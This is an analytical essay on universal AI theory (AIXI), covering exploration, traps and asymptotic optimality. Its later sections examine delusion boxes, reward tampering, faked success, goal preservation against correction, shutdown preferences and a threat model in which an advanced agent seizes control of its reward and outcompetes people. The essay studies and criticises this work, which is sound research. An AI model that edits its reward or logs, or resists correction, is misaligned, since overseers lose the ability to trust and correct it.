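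Kim and Lee built a version of AIQI with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock–paper–scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, running each eight times. AIQI collected more reward in the same computing time. To keep running times manageable, they limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 200 simulated futures per action, and to 40 on the grid. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach the best possible scores with far more computation.

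The theorem does not cover the version of AIQI that the researchers tested. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, their proof would require returns over 66 steps, at least 1,000 possible levels of return and 104 predictors. They used 2 to 12 predictors and 9 or 13 levels of return. They also left out the gap between N and H that the proof requires, because they regarded it as only a device for the proof.

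### Whether closer approximations perform better

AIQI has no environment model and no search, so it resembles AIXI's formula less than MC-AIXI-CTW does, but it performed better when computing time was short. The taxi program's rule of thumb likewise beat a full search on the slower machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised method, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI itself on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only if the set is broad enough.

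The premise can guide an engineer only if "closer" refers to method, and that guidance can be wrong when computing power is limited. A defender could instead define "closer" by results, so that AIQI counts as the closer approximation because it collected more reward. The premise would then be true by definition, because any successful program would count as close to AIXI, however it worked.

The premise would be more useful if it were limited to one design at a time. More sampling brings MC-AIXI-CTW's planning closer to exact planning, and its scores generally rose with the number of samples. A designer who has already chosen that architecture can reasonably expect more sampling to help. Choosing the architecture is harder, and bounded optimality is more relevant to that choice because it concerns what a program achieves on the machine available.

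### Evidence of influence

A system can resemble AIXI without being derived from it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, combines learning with Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, had earlier co-written the MC-AIXI-CTW paper. But Veness, Silver and their colleagues cited earlier Go programs as evidence that this kind of search works, which suggests that the method passed from Go to the approximation of AIXI.

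Where researchers have acknowledged an influence, the links to AIXI are clear, but the systems are small. Veness and colleagues say the theory directly inspired their agent, and Kim and Lee say Self-AIXI inspired AIQI. Ideas have also moved from practice to theory. Programmers were training networks to imitate search before Catt and colleagues analysed a universal version of the method. Model-free learning was well established in the 1980s, decades before Kim and Lee proved that a universal agent could be model-free.

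The theory could also have influenced design through people. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI and machine intelligence in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind two years later. Someone with a say in a leading laboratory's research therefore knew the theory well, but this does not show that any particular system would have been designed differently without it.

In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, concede that "arguably modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". This is strong evidence because few researchers have more reason than Legg and Hutter to claim credit for the theory. The word "mainly" leaves room for some influence, but the report gives no example of a major system built from the theory.

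The report's comparison with thermodynamics suggests how a theory might still help engineers who have gone ahead without it. Steam engines had been in use for more than a century when the French engineer Sadi Carnot analysed their limits in 1824. His work led to the rule that no heat engine can have an efficiency above 1 − C/H, where H is the temperature of its heat source and C that of its surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is one third. An engineer whose engine achieves 10% can see how much improvement is possible, and that hotter steam would raise the limit. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that came close to Carnot's ideal.

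AIXI's counterpart to Carnot's limit is the highest expected reward under the universal prior. No program can compute that number, so AI developers cannot use it to measure how far a system falls short or to decide which change would help most.

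## Exploration versus exploitation: what the theory makes clear

A theory may help engineers understand a problem even if it doesn't tell them how to solve it. The usual example is exploration versus exploitation, where an agent must decide when to give up the action that looks best to learn about another. Too much exploration wastes reward, while too little can leave the agent with a mediocre option forever. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves this trade-off "automatically, or rather, implicitly". How good this solution is depends heavily on the agent's prior, as a small example shows.

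### A choice between two levers

An agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever also gives a fixed reward, which the agent thinks is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The expected reward from a single pull of the right lever is only 0.2, so an agent that exploits will pull the left lever.

But one pull of the right lever reveals what it will always pay. If it pays 1, the agent can keep pulling it and collect m over m steps. If it pays 0, the agent has wasted one step and can collect 0.6 on each of the others. The expected total from trying right once is therefore

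0.2 × m + 0.8 × 0.6 × (m − 1) = 0.68m − 0.48

Pulling left throughout yields 0.6m, so exploring is better only if m is greater than 6. On average, exploring loses 0.48 once and gains 0.08 per step, so it takes six steps to break even. A Bayes-optimal agent, which does as well as possible on average according to its own prior, explores if it has seven steps left but not if it has five, without needing a special rule or bonus for novelty.

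Now suppose the right lever may also be a trap. With probability h, pulling it once means zero reward forever, and the other two possibilities share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Trying right is then worth (1 − h)(0.68m − 0.48). If h is 0.1, exploring is worthwhile only if m is greater than 36. Once h reaches 2/17, or about 12%, the agent never explores, however long its horizon, because (1 − h) × 0.68 is then at most 0.6.

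The right lever might still have given a reward of 1 per step. If so, the agent gets only 0.6 per step forever and never discovers its mistake, because pulling the left lever provides no evidence about the right one. This is why AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge only for the actions it takes.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average performance over its lifetime would eventually match that of an agent that knew the true environment. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can do this in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled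 way.

The failure can occur without a trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and spreads the other half over all possible steps, with less on later ones. If its discount factor is 0.9, it should try the uncertain action at the start, because doing so has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

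But suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is now only 1/103. Another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent should never try the action again, and it will not discover rewards that begin at step 1,000.

Each of these decisions is correct given the agent's beliefs. The agent fails only by a standard that ignores those beliefs and under which it must eventually succeed in every environment. Whether that standard is fair depends partly on how bad the beliefs can be.

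### Priors that block exploration

Some universal priors can make AIXI behave very badly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to almost any chosen policy, such as doing nothing. They start with an ordinary universal prior and add a lot of weight to an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

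In one version, the punishing environment has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior has a weight of 1/20, so the agent thinks punishment is ten times as likely as not. Following the policy never changes these odds, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts. Deviating has a value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it could forever follow a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right.

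The dogmatic prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, and it corresponds to a reference machine that needs only about four extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference" prior for agents with a finite lifetime. It scrambles the effects of actions to give every policy the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel" prior that prevents the computable version, AIXItl, from taking any action.

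This kind of dogma does not stop a very short-sighted agent from learning in prediction tasks. If AIXI maximises only its next reward, the prospect of endless punishment afterwards does not affect its choices, and it learns to predict well. The problem arises when an agent also gives weight to later rewards, which a single action could eliminate.

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not guarantee that it will act well either. Pareto optimality means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that, for the class of all computable environments, every policy has this property, even one that always does nothing. If a rival does better than a policy P in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1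 forever if the agent chooses as P does and 0 forever if it does not. P does better than the rival in that environment, so the rival cannot match P everywhere.

Wyeth regards these results as natural, because a prior contains knowledge or prejudice about the world, and an agent that expects exploration to be ruinous is right not to explore. Wyeth adds that people could still correct the agent's beliefs by giving it suitable experience. In the dogmatic case, a teacher could override a single action, and any reward above zero would rule out the punishing environment.

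This seems right as a defence of the agent's rationality, but it implies that AIXI behaves sensibly only if someone has chosen a sensible prior or already knows which actions are safe to force on it. AIXI's "automatic" handling of the trade-off therefore depends on that person's choice or knowledge.

### Three standards of eventual success

Theorists who want a standard that does not depend on the prior can use asymptotic optimality. At each step, they compare the value of the agent's policy with the highest value that any policy could still achieve from the same position in the true environment. The difference is the agent's shortfall. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, distinguish several ways in which it can vanish, including these:

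- Strong asymptotic optimality: the shortfall converges to zero with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average shortfall over all steps so far converges to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected shortfall converges to zero.

A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they occupy goes to zero. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the second lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and its average shortfall goes to zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall at each of those steps is at least 0.1, so it is not strongly optimal. Optimality in mean also allows serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability goes to zero.

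Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in every computable environment, at least if its discounting is computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But in another environment, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever, which the agent will never discover.

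An agent that makes random choices can avoid this problem. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore about 14 times in the first million steps, about 21 times in the first billion, and infinitely often in the long run, while the expected loss from exploring at each step shrinks to zero as t grows.

All three standards compare the agent with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current position. An agent that falls into an inescapable "hell" on its first move counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable when mistakes can be permanent.

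### Optimism, bursts and sampling

Researchers have designed several agents that meet one of these standards. AIXI meets none of them in the class of all computable environments.

| Method | Environments | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Any finite class without randomness | Exactly optimal after some finite time |
| Bursts of random actions | All computable environments without randomness | Weak optimality |
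| Thompson sampling | All computable environments | Optimality in mean |
| Exploring in proportion to expected learning | All computable environments | Strong optimality |

An optimistic agent assumes that it is in the best environment consistent with its experience. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts the assumption. With the two levers, it pulls the right one first because that might give a reward of 1, then switches to the left one if it gets 0. The agent either gets the reward it predicted or eliminates a hypothesis, so if it starts with finitely many hypotheses, it can get less than it predicted only finitely often.

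*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) also gives an upper bound on how long this takes. With ten possible environments and a discount factor of 0.9, there are at most 460 steps at which the agent's value is more than 0.1 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper proves weaker results for finite classes of environments that involve chance. But the argument does not extend to the class of all computable environments. Whatever the agent has seen, some program fits those observations and would give full reward after one more experiment, so an optimistic agent could keep experimenting forever.

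Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its experience. At step k, it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. It makes about 14 bursts and roughly 100 random actions in the first million steps. The bursts have to get longer because a better option may appear only after a long sequence of the right actions.

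This agent is weakly optimal if its discount factor is constant. Lattimore and Hutter also consider agents that look further ahead in proportion to their age. Such an agent would have to keep spending a substantial share of its life exploring to test its long-term options. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent of this kind can be even weakly optimal in all computable environments.

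Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, is a method for choosing among options with unknown odds. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of its discounted future reward, then picks again. In the two-lever example, a fifth of the agent's picks are the environment in which the right lever pays 1, so it first tries that lever after five picks on average.

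Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean but not strongly optimal, because the agent commits itself to each random pick. If testing a hypothesis takes two bad moves in a row, the agent is certain to make the second once it has made the first, so at that moment it always falls short of optimal performance by at least a fixed amount. Later papers cite this work for the claim that Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open.

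*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), avoids the problem with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). At every step, Inq decides whether to explore, and it is more likely to do so if it expects the result to change its beliefs a lot. Inq's prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero as its predictions become accurate for every course of action. The proof requires that Inq does not plan further and further ahead as time passes.

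The theorem guarantees eventual success but sets no limit on how long it takes, and the wait can be very long. For any particular ten-step experiment, the probability that Inq chooses to take the next step is at most 1 in 1,100, so the chance that it completes the experiment through ten such choices in a row is below 10^−30.

An agent that explores at random less and less often may never find a better option. Suppose an environment reveals a better option only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. The expected number of times it explores at one of these steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to only 1, so it may easily miss them all.

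### The price in worlds with traps

An agent that explores enough to succeed in every environment will also test the traps. Suppose the right lever has a 1/2 chance of being a trap. A Bayes-optimal agent never pulls it. A tenth of the time, an agent that uses Thompson sampling picks the hypothesis that the right lever gives a reward of 1. Pulling the left lever never changes that probability, so the agent is certain to pull the right lever eventually, after ten picks on average.

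Cohen, Catt and Hutter generalise this result in their paper on curiosity. They assume that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever. If an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event will either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which the researchers call incapacitation. For example, an autopilot that can no longer crash a plane has probably lost the ability to fly it.

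The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give full reward forever after one more try.
3. The agent would fall short in that environment forever, so it cannot be strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything.
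4. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and this goes to zero as the tries continue.

A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents, which can also escape if their opportunities for self-destruction become rare enough. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he never did, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

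The theorem does not specify when disaster will come, and a machine with a limited lifetime might never reach it. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Designers can build in knowledge that rules some out, such as those where jumping off a building brings endless reward. But this supports the theorem's main lesson that safety has to come from knowledge the agent did not get by exploring for itself.

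Cohen and colleagues propose getting this knowledge from a mentor, either a person or an already trusted program. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. The probability that it lets the mentor choose an action depends on how much it expects to learn. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee is only guaranteed to match the mentor, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

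### What this adds to bandit theory

Statisticians have studied the dilemma for decades in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. Even these problems are hard to solve, and Peter Whittle recalled in 1979 that one of them had exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

Bandit theory measures an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start. In the worst case, regret over T pulls of K machines must grow at least in proportion to √(KT). For ten machines and 100,000 pulls, √(KT) is 1,000, or 1% of the number of pulls. Engineers can compare an algorithm's worst-case regret with this rate before running it.

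The theory of general environments has no results this precise. When traps exist, worst-case regret grows in proportion to time, because a single mistake can deprive the agent of all later reward. Leike and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step goes to zero. The proof requires that the environment allow recovery from mistakes and that the discounting be well behaved, and it doesn't establish how fast the average falls. If the discount factor is constant, recovery must also become ever faster over time, which would happen in few realistic environments.

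An agent with a stronger asymptotic guarantee can even do worse over a realistic period. Leike and colleagues describe a problem in which a safe lever gives a reward slightly below 1, one of many other levers gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If the safe lever gives 0.99 and there are 1,000 others, a Bayes-optimal agent sticks with the safe lever, and its total reward over 1,000 pulls is 10 lower than that of an agent that knew the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so its total is about 500 lower. It overtakes the Bayes-optimal agent only after tens of thousands of pulls.

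The theory has added little to the methods engineers use for exploration. Thompson sampling is decades older than AIXI, and researchers had used optimism in simpler settings before Sunehag and Hutter generalised it. The theory is more useful for showing how much the usual guarantees depend on assuming that every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues observe that an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another. But an algorithm that assumes there are no traps can fail catastrophically when there is one.

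The two-lever example already suggests this, but the theorems show that no cleverer exploration rule would solve the problem. Without outside knowledge, a designer has to choose between an agent whose caution may be unfounded and one that will eventually test the traps. This is good evidence that an idealised theory can clarify a problem without solving it.

It is less clear how the theory applies to agents built on language models. These models learn first from records of what people did, and Genewein and colleagues note that such second-hand experience can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. They consider it an open question how far later training with rewards teaches the models to make decisions implicitly. The two levers would make a simple test. A model given the odds should try the right lever when at least seven pulls remain, and should leave that lever alone if the chance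 of a trap is 2/17 or more.

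## What the theory proves about agents not yet built

Researchers could give the lever test to any model they have today. Some theorists also use idealised agents to forecast how far more capable systems will behave, before anyone can test them. Their inference has two premises:

1. The ideal agent provably does X.
2. Future agents will resemble the ideal agent in the ways that matter for X.

The argument that future agents will tend to do X has two premises. The first is that agents, as the theory defines them, tend to do X. The second is that future agents will fit that definition closely enough for the result to apply, which depends on how engineers build and train real systems. Anyone can check the first premise by examining the proof and its assumptions, which need close attention because a small change in the agent's definition can reverse the result.

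### Exploratory engineering

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes reasoning about agents not yet built as "exploratory engineering", a term borrowed from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that physical law allows but nobody can yet build. For example, in 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would let someone write all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area in 2007.

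Spaceflight is the best-known precedent. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation relating a rocket's change in speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that it burns. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must start with at least 13 times its final mass to reach the 7.8 kilometres per second needed for a low orbit. Engineers could calculate this half a century before Sputnik. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also mention Alan Turing, who described what computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one, and researchers who have designed algorithms for quantum computers since the 1980s.

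They want similar foresight for AI because testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist. A theorem about all reward maximisers would also cover systems nobody has designed yet. They admit this stretches Drexler's concept. AIXI does not qualify, since no physical device could run it, so they rely on finite, computable variants. They hold that the results they discuss don't depend on infinite computation.

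The comparison with spaceflight is also weaker because the laws of motion apply to a rocket whatever its designers intend, but no law of nature makes a machine maximise expected reward. A theorem about reward maximisers applies to a future machine only if its builders or its training make it maximise expected reward.

### Agents that control their own input

Suppose the commuter's travel assistant receives a reward of 1 for each day its log shows an on-time arrival and 0 for every other day. If the assistant can edit the log, it can collect full reward without helping the commuter get to work.

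*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents such shortcuts by a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent. At first the box changes nothing.

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if it has one. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if it would earn full reward whenever there was no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once

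P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work gets the commuter in on time on 80% of days, the threshold is about 0.83. The assistant would usually switch sooner, because the calculation overstates the value of honest work.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident. AIXI might stop exploring before it discovers the box, so the argument shows what a reward maximiser would do if it found the box, not that it would always find it.

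They compare the reward maximiser with three other agents:

- A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal. It uses the box if faking those observations is quicker than reaching the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce something predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has written itself cannot tell it much about the world.

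The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward maximiser needs to change only the reward, so it can keep observing the world and planning. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for general AI. But a travel assistant built this way would lose interest in the commuter's journeys once it could predict them.

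In the second part of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward maximiser with a delusion box then has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They consider a case with only two possible programs, the agent's original code and a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0 forever. The original code always receives a reward of 1 and the simpleton always receives 0, so the agent maximises reward by preventing the change.

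They think the conclusion holds more widely, but their argument covers only this case, and only for an agent that already knows its environment. They call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" because they did not prove them all rigorously.

### Whether an agent protects its goals

An agent that can rewrite its own code could change its goals. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. Bill Hibbard formalised one version of this argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He proved that an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict increase in value would not choose to change its utility function.

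In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

Suppose the agent expects to win 60% of its games if it keeps its present goal, but only 5% if it stops trying to win. Entering the command costs nothing. Three kinds of agent would calculate its average utility per game differently:

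| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for the effect on its play | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and its designers may struggle to stop it. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, so it might enter it by chance or damage its own circuits without seeing why that matters. The realistic agent does not change its goal.

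Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function in the situations it reaches. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true even of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties.

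Omohundro's general claim thus became conditional. An agent will protect its goals if it foresees how a modification would change its behaviour and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they are defined to maximise exactly what the designers measure. Comparing them with the other two agents is more informative, because it shows two design features that engineers can look for. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise its utility as measured at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to change its goal.

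The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, that only the agent can make them, and that its beliefs about the world and its utility don't depend on them. It also guarantees safety only by the standard of the original goal. If the designers got that goal wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to learn its goal gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. Because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run, the agent may even remove a rule that makes it explore at random, so it might not stay asymptotically optimal even if it started out that way.

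Whether an agent resists correction also depends on its training objective. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt studied agents whose actions a person may override. They found that some standard kinds of agent could ignore the possibility of being overridden. An agent that ignores it has no reason to prevent a person from stepping in.

An agent that protects its goal may still fake success. The realistic chess player would not change its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. For the travel assistant, changing the goal corresponds to editing the rule that turns the log into a score, and faking success corresponds to editing the log. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a design principle that removes the incentive to edit the rule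 by having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The agent may still want to edit the log, because the current rule would give a false entry a full score.

### Death and the missing probability

AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. For example, there might be two possible percepts, each with a probability of 0.4. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions.

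A dead agent collects no further reward, so the formula in effect gives death a reward of 0. Whether death is good or bad for the agent depends on the other rewards available. Suppose the two percepts bring rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and only the next reward counts. Carrying on is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. An action that leads to certain death is worth 0, so the agent avoids it.

Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of carrying on to 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.24. Certain death is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die. In most theories of choice, subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the choice, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here the reward for death does not appear in the formula, so it stays at 0.

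Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards can't be negative, and some other action has a value above zero, the agent never chooses certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses death whenever it can. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end its existence would be a significant design problem.

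AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and surviving distorts what it learns. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step. AIXI also considers an otherwise identical environment without this risk. Each time AIXI survives a step, the probability of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one falls by 10%, so after 50 steps it has fallen by a factor of about 190. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

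Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero for the actions it takes, however high the true chance is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, just as an agent that has always kept away from a cliff has no evidence that jumping is safe. So a theorem about an agent that knows its environment does not necessarily apply to AIXI, even though both maximise expected reward.

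The preference for death also depends on the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter examine the alternative, which treats the missing probability as ignorance, using an agent that assumes the worst. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is a reward of 0, so the agent behaves as it would under the death interpretation. But if 1 is subtracted from every reward, the worst continuation is a reward of −1. In the example, carrying on is then worth −0.24 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.44, while an action after which the agent can predict nothing is worth −1, so the agent prefers to carry on. Wyeth and Hutter point out that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

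Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ones they studied. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, predicts with context trees whose probabilities always add up to 1, so any preference it had about being switched off would depend on what, if anything, its designers specified about the reward afterwards. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about future machines, but better evidence that a designer may give an agent a preference about shutdown without ever mentioning it.

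### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must infer its goal from its observations and does not start out wanting to control its input. Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

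Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, the reward matches the paper. The agent then has reason to care only about what the camera sees.

The decision to run this test resembles the choice between two levers. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has m steps left, and setting up a paper with a 1 on it costs one step's reward. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis. If the box hypothesis is true, the paper does no harm, and the agent still gets 0.6 per step. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gets 1. The test is worthwhile if

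(0.6 + 0.4p)(m − 1) > 0.6m

which means that m must be greater than 1 + 1.5/p. An agent that considers the hypotheses equally likely should run the test if it has more than four steps left. One that gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance needs more than 151.

The full argument needs these premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its rewards.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the benefit exceeds the cost.
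3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses without risking much reward.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

The first four lead to the conclusion that the agent will want to intervene in its own reward. Adding the last two leads to a prediction of catastrophe. The agent could always use more energy to further reduce the risk of an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damaging the camera. If it could outcompete people for energy, it would leave them without enough to survive.

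These premises are plausible generalisations about advanced agents, and several use words like "strong" or "much" that would need exact definitions in a theorem. The argument is therefore less certain than the proofs about self-modification, but it covers more kinds of agent and is easier to dispute one step at a time. Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem, and have concerns about all of them. Myopia would give the agent too few steps to benefit from the test. Imitation learning would have it copy people instead of planning for reward. Risk aversion might make it unwilling to experiment. Quantilization would have it pick at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions, and inverse reinforcement learning would have it infer a goal from people's behaviour.

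### Whether the conclusion was built into the model

A critic could say that Ring and Orseau assumed what they set out to show. They made reward part of the agent's input, gave the agent control of its input and told it to maximise reward. Given that setup, we would expect the agent to rewrite its input.

This is true, but a short proof can still be useful because it shows how few assumptions the conclusion requires. Any design that shares those assumptions will share the problem, and the proof also suggests which assumption to change. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that an agent can avoid the delusion box if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and maximises a utility function defined on its own model of the world. For a travel assistant of this kind, utility would depend on whether, according to its model, the commuter had arrived on time. Editing the log would not raise that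 utility, because the model would include the fact that the assistant had made the entry up. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this to people who refuse addictive drugs because they can foresee how addiction would change their motives.

Such an agent needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways, like someone who tries to dry their hair with a pistol, mistaking it for a hair dryer. That answers the worry about crude errors, but designers would still have to find which parts of the agent's model represent "the commuter" and "on time", which is Soares's problem of ontology identification.

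Another proposal is to have the agent treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, as in Russell's assistance game. De Font Reaulx recommends treating reward this way in slides from 2026. Such an agent would seem to have no reason to forge its rewards.

Cohen and colleagues' argument is a reply to this, because their agent already treats its observations as information about its goal but still has to decide what that information refers to. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The disagreement is therefore about the third premise, whether designers can give an advanced agent a strong enough built-in conviction about what its reward stands for. In the camera example that conviction would have to be very strong, because an agent with a million steps ahead of it would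 skip the test only if it gave the camera hypothesis a probability below about 1.5 in a million.

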